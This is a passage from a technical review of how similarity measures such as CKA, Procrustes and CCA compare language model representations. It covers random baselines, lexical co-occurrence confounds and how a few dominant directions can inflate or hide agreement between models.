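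Tang and colleagues used debiased CKA because ordinary CKA gave two unrelated random tables with 200 inputs and 8,192 units a score of 0.976. Debiased CKA between the seven pretrained models still ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. When they randomly reinitialized every parameter and repeated the measurement, the average fell to 0.46, with most pairs between 0.31 and 0.54.

Two untrained language models can therefore have a debiased similarity score of nearly 0.5. If we treat the untrained score of 0.46 as zero, the pretrained models are (0.69 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46), or 43%, of the way to perfect similarity. This figure is only a rough guide, because training could replace all of the initial similarity with other shared structure, in which case the whole 0.69 would be learned.

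Tang and colleagues attribute the increase to training, probably through similar data and objectives. Their experiment supports this but doesn't show what the models learned in common. An untrained language model gives every token its own random vector, so "doctor" is about as far from "physician" as from "gravel". Merely learning which words occur in similar contexts could therefore raise the score considerably.

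The results count against using CKA to detect model theft. One such method, REEF, treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated, but every pair of pretrained models scored above 0.5. Even after debiasing, base Qwen3-1.7b was slightly more similar to base Qwen2.5-7b (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). Both base models are from the Qwen family and may well share training data, so calling them unrelated would be a little strong.

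Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, reports the opposite pattern for Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base in their middle layers:

| Models | CKA | Neighbor overlap | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.013–0.015 | 0.18–0.30 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Untrained | 0.81–0.82 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.95 |

Cárdenas Piepereit blames a few very large activations in the trained models, which could well explain why those models scored low. The untrained models probably scored high because the layers have many more units (896 and 768) than there were inputs (24 pairs of concepts, so at most 48 items). Two tables of independent random numbers with those dimensions have an ordinary CKA of about 0.95, and Procrustes similarity is inflated too. Neighbor overlap, whose baseline doesn't depend on width, was three to six times higher in the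 trained models than in the untrained ones.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Random baselines have also raised doubts about sparse autoencoders. Researchers often judge the features these extract by automatic interpretability, in which a language model describes what activates a feature and a second test measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models.

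Two of the randomized versions had random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. One kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), and the other randomized them too. A third version used the Pythia weights from before training. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector at every token, so even repeated words got unrelated vectors.

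In the largest model, interpretability scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control was near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions did noticeably worse. On several measures, the versions with matched weight sizes were closer to the trained model than the weights from before training were. This is another reason to report the scale of a random baseline's weights.

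A repeated word still produces a recognizable pattern after passing through random weights, which is probably enough for an autoencoder to find a feature that someone can describe as "the word 'bank'". Heap and colleagues found evidence of this by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in the random models responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as more abstract features would. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

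In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but randomized parts of the autoencoder. Their baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing specific facts, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. One baseline is only partly random, though, because it lets each feature's direction move during training as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction learned in training, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, one of the models they used, typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

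## Word identity and co-occurrence in language models

The language models that Tang and colleagues compared may have become more similar during pretraining partly because they all learned which words occur in similar contexts. For example, "doctor" often appears near "nurse" and "hospital", and any model that predicts text well has to learn this.

The lexical baseline is the similarity that word identity and word co-occurrence alone would produce. For example, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have identical word counts, while "A terrier attacked its owner" shares no words with either. If we instead average one vector per word, learned from co-occurrence, the third sentence is close to the first two because "terrier" occurs in much the same contexts as "dog". The first two are identical under both methods, even though they differ in who bit whom.

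### How counts turn into geometry

Static embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe learn one fixed vector per word, using only the words that appear near it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a formula for what these methods learn. Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j appear in the same short stretch of text. The formula uses the table

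M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i·P_j) / (P_ij + P_i·P_j).

An entry is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts. If chance predicts that they occur together once per million stretches of text and they do so three times, the entry is 2 × (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1.

The dimensions of the embedding are the leading eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. If the table has no negative eigenvalues and the embedding has enough dimensions, the inner product of two word vectors equals their entry in M. The Gram matrix of a static embedding is then a table of co-occurrence statistics. Since CKA compares Gram matrices, two embeddings trained on different text would score 1 if the co-occurrence statistics were the same in both. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) computes all its word embeddings directly from a centered version of M,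 which is also a convenient way to build a lexical baseline.

Such tables can produce very regular shapes. In a made-up example, each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.4 with the seasons next to it and 0.1 with the opposite season. After centering, the embedding is:

| Season | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
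| Autumn | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

The first two dimensions place the seasons in order around a circle, although the table records only how often their names occur together. The third dimension adds a small oscillation.

Karkada and colleagues prove that words' coordinates are sine waves whenever co-occurrence depends only on the distance between words along a cycle. If co-occurrence also falls off exponentially with distance, the slowest waves are the largest. The months of the year roughly meet this condition, and they form a circle in both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model. Historical years, which don't wrap around, form an open curve. For US states, the leading directions vary gradually across the map. A linear probe can read the year from a fairly small number of the leading directions, so probes that find dates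 or places in two language models may be finding the same word statistics in both.

Choosing words that never appear together does not remove this structure. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from a table covering 25,000 words, and a 1,000-dimensional embedding still arranged the months in a circle (leaving out the ambiguous "May"). Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, so their co-occurrences with each month reflect its place in the year. Adding a few highly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding number words was not.

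Word co-occurrence also reflects categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database of word relationships such as an owl being a bird and a bird being an animal. Words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, and the effect falls off roughly exponentially with distance. From this relationship alone, they derive an embedding whose main directions split broad categories first and finer ones later. In their example, the second direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score each possible next token.

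Earlier researchers had explained part of this geometry by its usefulness. If the direction that turns an animal into a bird is perpendicular to the direction for "animal", a model can change the kind of animal without changing whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart obtained nearly perpendicular directions from a fitted co-occurrence curve, without a language model. They conclude that the organization is "not driven by" its function. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because co-occurrence could be enough to produce the pattern in word embeddings while function also contributes to it in a language model.

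Unembedding vectors are also the part of a language model most like a static embedding, since each token has one fixed vector. The middle layers also use context. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, the circle of months becomes more regular as the activations pass through the network. So co-occurrence can explain a good deal of the geometry that language models share, but we can't tell from these results how much.

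### A test against word2vec, GloVe and scrambled prompts

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) argue that co-occurrence cannot explain the similarity between language models. They compared 23 base models (models without instruction tuning) from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2, DeepSeek and Pythia families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models about 300 words from the vocabulary of a word2vec model trained on Google News, divided into three groups of 100 by lexical density, which is a word's average cosine similarity to other words in word2vec.

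They put each word into six prompt templates. The neutral one is "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. The others ask about the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. For each template, they recorded the activations at the word and compared models with debiased CKA, calibrated with 200 row shuffles. At matching relative depths, the score stayed above 0.7 for most model pairs, with a modest drop near the final layers. They found similar scores in a second experiment, which took 40 words and compared the activations for each one across 100 Wikipedia passages.

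Debiasing and calibration don't remove lexical similarity, so Hu and colleagues added two kinds of control. They compared the language models with word2vec and GloVe, and with one another on scrambled prompts. To scramble the prompts, they pooled the words from all the templates and reassigned them to positions at random.

At every depth, language models resembled one another more on real prompts than on scrambled prompts, and more than they resembled either static embedding. The gap between real and scrambled prompts widened in deeper layers. Pairwise Mann–Whitney tests, which compare the ranks of two sets of scores, gave p < 0.0001 for every control. The rank-biserial correlation was above 0.82, so a randomly chosen score from real prompts is higher than a randomly chosen control score at least 91% of the time. Hu and colleagues interpret these results as "ruling out surface-level lexical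 co-occurrence as an explanation".

The difference is large, though the p-value overstates the evidence because the scores are not independent. Each model appears in many pairs, and the three Ministral models derive from a larger Mistral model. Even if the difference were perfectly reliable, we could not infer from it what fraction of the similarity is lexical.

Two language models can resemble each other much more than either resembles word2vec, even if they share only co-occurrence structure. Suppose each model's dissimilarity matrix correlates at 0.90 with the true lexical dissimilarity matrix, while word2vec's correlates at only 0.60. If everything else in the three matrices is unrelated, the language models correlate with each other at 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and each correlates with word2vec at 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54.

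Word2vec must be a noisy estimate of those statistics. It has one vector for all senses of a word, it keeps a limited number of dimensions, and this version was trained on news articles, while language models are trained on a much wider range of text. Comparing word2vec with GloVe would give some idea of the noise, since both are meant to capture the same structure, but Hu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

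The scrambled prompts are also hard to interpret, because both the similarity that remains after scrambling and the similarity that disappears may be lexical. Scrambling keeps the same tokens, which could explain the similarity that remains. A clear prompt about one word probably helps a model represent that word and its usual associates, while a jumble of unrelated words mixes in other associations, which could explain the drop. The drop shows that context affects what the models share, but not that the shared structure goes beyond co-occurrence.

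*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) controls for token identity by expressing the same abstract rules in two vocabularies with no words in common, then computing CKA between the two sets of activations. The same design would work for comparing two models, with one vocabulary for each. Corresponding words in the two vocabularies would also have to be unrelated, because replacing "cat" with "dog" throughout changes the token but hardly changes which words it usually appears with.

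Lexical density affected the two controls differently. Language models matched word2vec and GloVe best on the densest 100 words, and scores varied significantly with density (p < 0.0001). On scrambled prompts, Hu and colleagues detected no effect of density on the similarity between language models (p = 0.78). The first result may arise because static embeddings measure the relations among dense words more accurately, in which case the low scores for sparse words would partly reflect poor measurement of lexical structure. Either way, the lexical share of a similarity score may depend heavily on which words a researcher picks.

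Hu and colleagues also studied how context changes a word's activations, using about 1,000 words. They calculated each word's shift by subtracting its activations under the neutral prompt from those under another prompt, which cancels whatever the word contributes equally to both. To predict a word's shift in one model, they averaged the shifts of other words in that model, giving more weight to words whose shifts were similar to that word's in a second model. This worked much better than using shuffled weights or random vectors.

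However, words that appear in similar contexts may simply shift in similar ways. Weights based on word2vec similarity would test this; shuffled weights can't isolate it because they destroy lexical similarity along with everything else. The shifts do depend on lexical properties. Denser words moved less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and more concrete words moved in less variable directions. The shifts also became more similar to those of Qwen2.5-32B as scores on the MMLU knowledge test rose, with a correlation of 0.78 across 16 models. Five of those 16 are smaller Qwen2.5 models, so similarity within the model family may contribute to this correlation.

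### Measuring the lexical share

A partial correlation estimates how similar two models are once lexical similarity is held fixed. It needs three dissimilarity matrices for the same inputs, one for each model and one for lexical structure. For single words, the lexical matrix can come from a static embedding. For sentences, one can use word counts and averaged word vectors together. If r_AB is the correlation between the two models' matrices, and r_AL and r_BL are their correlations with the lexical matrix, then

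partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AL·r_BL) / √( (1 − r_AL²)(1 − r_BL²) ).

The product r_AL·r_BL is the correlation the models would have if the measured lexical structure were all they shared. Suppose the models correlate at 0.70, and each correlates with the lexical matrix at 0.60. Lexical structure then accounts for 0.36 of the 0.70, and the partial correlation is 0.34/0.64 = 0.53. If each instead correlates with the lexical matrix at 0.80, lexical structure accounts for 0.64 of the same 0.70, and the partial correlation falls to 0.06/0.36 = 0.17.

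This applies the idea of regressing out the inputs' Gram matrix to distances. It can handle lexical similarity that varies by degree, whereas within-group shuffles would need artificial cutoffs. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) uses a version of it for models of spoken language and reports the share of the remaining error that a second matrix explains. With one matrix of each kind, that share is the squared partial correlation, which is 28% and 3% in the two examples.

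Other properties of words may need their own matrices. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) argues that concreteness drives much of the similarity between language models and human judgments about words. Word length, frequency and the number of tokens in a word could similarly affect a comparison between two models.

### A noisy lexical matrix corrects too little

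The correction is complete only if the lexical matrix is accurate. Suppose two models share only lexical structure and correlate at 0.70. The corrected correlation should be zero. The table shows the corrected correlation when the lexical matrix contains random errors. The matrix's reliability is its squared correlation with the true lexical matrix.

| Reliability of the lexical matrix | Each model's correlation with it | Partial correlation |
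|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The row for a reliability of 0.50 nearly matches the earlier example, in which the models correlated with the lexical matrix at 0.60 and the remainder was 0.53. Those numbers could mean either that the models share a lot of nonlexical structure or that they share none and the lexical matrix has a reliability of 0.51.

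Other fields have run into the same problem. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that controlling for an imperfectly measured variable can produce false positives almost every time, with the highest error rates in large samples with moderately reliable measures. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, trace the peak at moderate reliability to an assumption that the confounder and the predictor are equally reliable. They prove that when only the confounder is measured with error, the false remainder grows steadily as reliability falls, as it does in the table. Adding inputs only makes the false remainder more precise and therefore more statistically significant.

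A second static embedding can help estimate the reliability of the first. Suppose both language models correlate at 0.60 with both word2vec and GloVe, and the two embeddings correlate at 0.60 with each other. If the embeddings are equally reliable and their errors are independent, each has a reliability of 0.60. The lexical part of the models' similarity is then 0.36/0.60 = 0.60, and the corrected remainder is (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.25, less than half the uncorrected 0.53. If word2vec and GloVe share some errors, their reliability is below 0.60 and 0.25 is still too high.

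In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared eight instruction-tuned language models on 5,000 common English nouns. For each model, they averaged the similarity matrices of the other seven over all layers to get a consensus. They used FastText, a static embedding, as a lexical reference.

| Reference | RSA with a language model | Neighbor overlap, k = 5 to 200 |
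|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | 0.74 | 0.51–0.56 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15–0.21 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16–0.19 |

If the consensus also correlates with FastText at about 0.20, the partial correlation controlling for FastText is (0.74 − 0.04)/0.96 = 0.73, almost the same as the original 0.74. For lexical structure to explain the whole 0.74, FastText's reliability would have to be as low as about 0.05, which seems very low for an embedding trained on a large part of the web. These figures therefore support Hu and colleagues' conclusion better than their own controls do.

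The BERT row is a reason for caution, though. BERT is itself a language model and encodes a lot about word meaning, yet it matches the other models even less well than FastText does. A low score can evidently come from the way researchers extract and compare the vectors. Prompts that focused on the word gave a consensus score of about 0.80, but the score fell to 0.57 when Schiekiera and colleagues averaged each word's activations over 50 natural sentences. Part of the similarity may therefore come from the way models respond to a fixed prompt.

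### The same problem in comparisons with the brain

Neuroscientists have done more to measure what simple features explain. They often rate a language model by its brain score, which is how well a linear regression on the model's activations predicts brain recordings from people reading or hearing the same text. An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL explained all the explainable variance in one fMRI dataset. Many researchers read such results as evidence that brains and language models process language in similar ways.

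Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalyzed the data. The original study had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could appear in both. Brain activity changes slowly, which makes neighboring sentences easy to predict from each other. With such a split, a model that knew only which sentences were close together in time beat GPT2-XL. Feghhi and colleagues then kept whole passages together and asked how much of GPT2-XL's remaining predictive power simple features could account for:

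| Features, added in order | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| Separate vectors for different senses of a word | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

The static embeddings in the table are averages of a transformer's activations, so they might contain more than co-occurrence information, but GloVe gave similar results (82% and 87%). For an untrained GPT2-XL, length and position alone accounted for 98% and 100%. These percentages are shares of a small quantity, because GPT2-XL predicted only 3–4% of the variance in the recordings. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that context might contribute more in datasets with more recordings per person.

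In a wider follow-up, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) found that static embeddings predict brain activity less well than every contextual model they tested, on all three datasets. This is compatible with the table because language models encode a sentence's position in a passage and static embeddings don't. Static embeddings can predict less well than a language model in a direct comparison and still account for most of its success once simple features explain the rest. Hu and colleagues made this kind of direct comparison between language models and static embeddings (word2vec and GloVe).

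Two other studies also suggest that words are the main source of the match. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, reordered, removed and replaced words in 627 sentences before giving them to the models, and concluded that the content of the words mattered more than their arrangement. However, they split the set of sentences randomly, so their scores have the problem just described. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain activity during scene perception with token counts from descriptions of the scenes. The counts matched nearly the same brain regions as full language models did.

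Researchers could apply the stepwise method to two language models. They would predict one model's activations from text length, position and static embeddings, then measure how much adding the other model's activations improves prediction on held-out passages.

### Whether co-occurrence should be removed

According to the distributional hypothesis, a word's meaning comes from the words it appears with. If that is even partly true, removing co-occurrence from a comparison also removes some of the meaning. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) notes that raw co-occurrence tables miss indirect relations between words, but embeddings derived from them can recover such relations, as happened with the names of the months after Karkada and colleagues deleted their direct co-occurrences.

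Text statistics also carry information about the senses. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) used word embeddings to predict people's ratings of how they experience concepts through sight, hearing and other channels. Across 2,859 words, the distances between words' predicted ratings correlated at 0.54 with the distances between their actual ratings. Sight was easier to predict than taste or smell. Karkada and colleagues note that language models represent hues as a color wheel despite learning only from text, and suggest that simple word statistics may explain this.

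Whether to remove co-occurrence depends on the claim. Someone who claims that two models both encode which words are related has no reason to remove it, because it is the information in question. The same goes for the claim that models converge because text reflects the world, since models may learn about the world through co-occurrence. A researcher who claims that two models share an abstract concept of deception needs to remove co-occurrence. Otherwise, the similarity score could come from both models grouping "lie", "fraud" and "trick", which would be little evidence of how they represent deceptive statements that contain no such words.

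Claims of the second kind may be easier to test with inputs whose similarity in wording doesn't match their similarity in meaning than by subtracting a noisy lexical matrix afterward. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) did this with idioms. An "eager beaver" is a hardworking person, but word-by-word synonyms turn the phrase into "impatient rodent". A model that represents the idiom's meaning should place it closer to "hardworking person" than to "impatient rodent". The models tested produced high similarities but relied largely on the individual words. The paper also rescaled the similarities so that random phrases marked the bottom of the scale, much as calibration does for scores between networks. Newer models probably handle common idioms better, but the design would work just as well for comparing two of them. If both models place an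 idiom near its true meaning and away from its literal synonyms, matching vocabulary cannot be the reason, though the contexts in which the whole phrase appears still could be.

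## How a few large directions set the score and hide the small ones

Two networks with 51 directions of variation can agree on only one of them and still have a CKA of 0.98, because CKA gives that direction nearly all the weight. Debiasing, shuffling and controls for vocabulary may leave such a score almost unchanged, because the agreement on that direction is real.

### Variance counts by its square

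Written out in full, the sum over pairs of principal directions that Kornblith and colleagues derive for linear CKA is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ·μⱼ·⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) ).

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction of X, and uᵢ lists the inputs' positions along that direction, scaled to length 1. μⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities for Y. A direction that both networks share, with variance λ in each, adds λ² to the numerator. If one shared direction has 50 times the variance of another, it adds 2,500 times as much.

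Suppose each network has one direction with 50% of its variance and fifty directions with 1% each. The squared variances sum to 0.25 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.255. If the networks share the large direction and none of the small ones, CKA is 0.25/0.255, about 0.98.

Procrustes similarity weights directions less steeply. The Procrustes overlap is the largest inner product between X and any rotation of Y, after both tables are rescaled to size 1. Procrustes similarity, as defined earlier, equals 1 − √(2 − 2 × overlap). A shared direction adds √(λμ) to the overlap, or λ when the two variances are equal. The large direction then counts 50 times as much as a small one. The mean CCA correlation does not weight directions by variance.

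| What the networks share | CKA | Procrustes overlap | Procrustes similarity | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 directions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All but one small direction | 0.9996 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Only the large direction | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Only the fifty small directions | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.98 |

The table assumes unlimited inputs, so small samples don't explain any of these values. With 1,000 inputs, the shuffled baseline for CKA would be only about 0.004, because the effective dimension is 1/0.255, or 3.9. The 0.98 would therefore be highly significant in a permutation test.

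A safety-relevant feature, such as whether a statement is deceptive, could easily be one of the 1% directions. If the second network had an unrelated direction in its place, CKA would fall by only 0.0004, too little to notice. But a linear probe works if the property separates the inputs cleanly along its direction, even when that direction has little of the total variance, so a probe could be perfect on the first network and useless on the second.

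Rare properties are especially easy to miss. If a property shifts the activations by a distance s and appears in a share p of the inputs, it contributes a variance of p(1 − p)s². That is 0.0099s² when 1% of the inputs have the property and 0.25s² when half do. A deception feature therefore has about 25 times as much variance in a balanced set of honest and deceptive statements as in text where 1% of statements are deceptive.

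Weighting directions by size can be justified, though. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained from different random starts, direction by direction, and found that mainly the largest directions matched. In a late layer with 64 units, the shared part had only about ten dimensions, the number of classes in the dataset. If most small directions differ from one training run to the next, two runs of the same network will get a high similarity score only if the score gives those directions little weight. But it then also gives little weight to any small direction that matters.

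### Where large directions come from in language models

The average activation vector in a language model is usually far from zero. In some layers it is so long that the activation vectors of any two tokens point in almost the same direction, a property called anisotropy. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced this property to one to five of the 768 units in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, one unit had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

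A constant offset raises cosine similarity but has no effect on CKA, which subtracts each unit's mean. However, some of these outlier units also vary a lot between tokens. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one unit from layer 11 of BERT, cosine similarities over the other 767 units explained less than 5% of the variation in the original similarities. They reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance, so RSA has the same weakness.

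The outlier units that controlled the similarity scores did not influence the models' predictions to the same degree. When Timkey and van Schijndel set each unit to zero in turn, the predicted word probabilities often changed most for other units. The outlier units were strongly correlated with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, and two models could easily have these correlations in common without sharing anything about meaning.

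Many newer models also have massive activations, which are enormous values at a few tokens, typically including the first. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. In the middle layers of models with such large values, one or two principal directions explained 50–90% of the variance, while models without such values needed hundreds of directions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the activation vector at the affected token has nearly the same length throughout the middle layers and points in nearly the same direction for every input.

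Tokens in the first position can account for almost all the variance in a dataset. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the top principal direction in GPT-2 held 96.7% of the variance with all tokens included and 3.9% without the first position. Two networks that shared only a direction with 96.7% of the variance in each would have a CKA above 0.998.

Averaging over tokens creates a further problem because a fixed vector at the first token contributes less to the average of a longer text. An activation of 8,000 becomes 800 in the average over a 10-token text and 200 over a 40-token text. The largest direction of the averaged representation then mostly encodes text length. Two models with massive activations would both have such a direction, so their CKA could be close to 1 even if they represented the texts' content in unrelated ways. Centering doesn't remove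 this effect because the contribution varies from text to text. In a related case, Cárdenas Piepereit noticed while debugging that almost any two words had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 when the average included all tokens.

Massive activations may be hard to eliminate by changing a model's architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested the idea that they arise because the residual stream serves too many functions. In the experiment, models with 160 million and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for the answer. The models rebuilt the outlier at the start token inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger.

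Extreme inputs have the same effect as extreme tokens. If one input lies far enough from the rest in both networks, CKA approaches 1, even if the two representations are otherwise unrelated. If a different input is extreme in each network, CKA approaches 1/(n − 1)² for n inputs, or about one in a million for 1,000 inputs. Debiased CKA leaves out the outlier's inner product with itself, but this only partly solves the problem. When the same input is extreme in both networks, the debiased score approaches the correlation between the other inputs' positions along the outlier's direction in each network, and all other directions still drop out of the score.

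CKA often shows a "block structure" in large vision networks, in which many consecutive layers appear nearly identical. In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) cite earlier work that attributes the blocks to a few dominant images. When they restricted the comparison to each image's nearest neighbors, the blocks faded or disappeared.

### What each remedy removes

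Dropping the first token is easy and loses little when that token is only a start marker, but if the text begins with a real word, the researcher loses that word. Dropping the token is also not always enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Pythia-160M, removing the first position lowered the top direction's share only from 92% to 88%, and excluding special tokens as well made no difference. Researchers should therefore check the variance of the top direction after dropping tokens. They can instead cap extreme values, as Huh and colleagues did, but this introduces a threshold that can affect the results.

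Standardizing divides each unit by its standard deviation so all units have equal variance. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought cosine similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity and removed an apparent loss of quality in later layers. But standardizing also amplifies units that carry mostly noise, and it makes CKA depend on how the units line up with the principal directions.

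The example with cat, dog, car and truck shows this dependence. Standardizing lowers CKA from 0.94 to 0.69. Network A has a separate unit for each of its two directions, so standardizing changes their shares of the variance from 80% and 20% to 50% each. Network B spreads each direction equally over both units, so the units already have equal variance and standardizing changes nothing. If both networks had one unit per direction, CKA after standardizing would be 0.50, and if both spread their directions as B does, it would still be 0.94. Rotating the networks doesn't change ordinary CKA, but it can change CKA after standardizing.

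A researcher can keep a few large directions from dominating the score by rescaling the principal directions, instead of the units, to equal variance. But the comparison then becomes a form of CCA and fails on wide layers as CCA does. Kornblith and colleagues note that regularized CCA can give weightings between these two extremes, but the researcher then has to choose how much to regularize.

Removing the top components deletes the largest directions and leaves the rest unchanged. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) traces the approach to "all-but-the-top", a 2018 method for word embeddings. In the example with 51 directions, removing the largest one from each network would lower CKA from 0.98 to 0 if the networks shared only that direction, and leave it at 1 if they shared all 51. It would also raise the effective dimension from 3.9 to 50. With 1,000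 inputs, ordinary CKA would then have a baseline of about 0.05, so debiasing matters more after removal.

Some researchers remove units instead. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five highest-variance units before computing CKA between a model's activations on clean and altered text. Both sets come from the same model, so the five units are the same in each. Two different models would need separate lists of units, and removing a few units would not remove a large direction spread over hundreds of them.

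A large direction may also be part of what the network computes. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) studied last-layer units that take extreme values for most inputs, unlike massive activations, which occur at specific tokens. Many models use these units to favor common words, and the other units counteract them when a common word would be wrong. Deleting the outlier units from a comparison therefore hides a mechanism that the models share. In the four-word example, removing the top direction would lower CKA to 0, even though the networks do agree about animals and vehicles.

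No fixed number of components is right for every model, so reporting debiased CKA with none, one, two, five and ten removed is more informative. If the score stays high, the similarity extends beyond the largest directions. If it collapses after one removal, the next step is to find out what that direction encodes. A researcher who picks the number after seeing the scores should include that choice in the permutation test, as they would a search over layers.

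### Tests against probe accuracy and behavior

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested which similarity measures detect changes that matter. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they compared the reduced representation with the original and trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative movie reviews. They counted a deletion as detected once it changed a measure's score more than retraining the network from a different random start did.

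| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80%, and guessing would give 50%. CKA therefore detected the change only after the probe had lost more than half its advantage over guessing and about 23 of the 768 components remained. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the canonical directions that account for more of the activations.

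That measure failed the opposite test. Ding and colleagues compared two BERT models that differed only in their random initialization. By that measure, their seventh layers were less similar to each other than the seventh layer was to any other layer of its own network. CKA distinguished corresponding layers from distant ones, and Procrustes did so once the layers were four or five apart. A measure that is sensitive to small directions is also sensitive to the random differences between training runs.

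Ding and colleagues then checked whether larger differences in representation went with larger differences in performance. The table gives Spearman correlations for the language models:

| What varied between the models | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining run (two probing tasks) | 0.86–0.89 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Deleted components and pretraining run | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
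| Fine-tuning run (sentences with misleading word overlap) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs (two stress tests) | 0.07–0.24 | 0.12–0.23 | 0.03–0.20 |

Procrustes was the most consistent. Ding and colleagues suggest that this is because, for two representations that differ only in the sizes of their directions, the squared Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences between those sizes, while CKA depends on their fourth powers. But no measure did well in the last row, where the models were tested on inputs unlike their training data. Safety researchers often care most about behavior on such inputs.

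*ReSi*, Klabunde and colleagues' benchmark of 24 measures, covers more kinds of models. Across its six tests, CKA ranked first for language models but eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Procrustes ranked in the top half for all three. The earlier comparisons that Klabunde and colleagues review in their survey had no consistent winner either.

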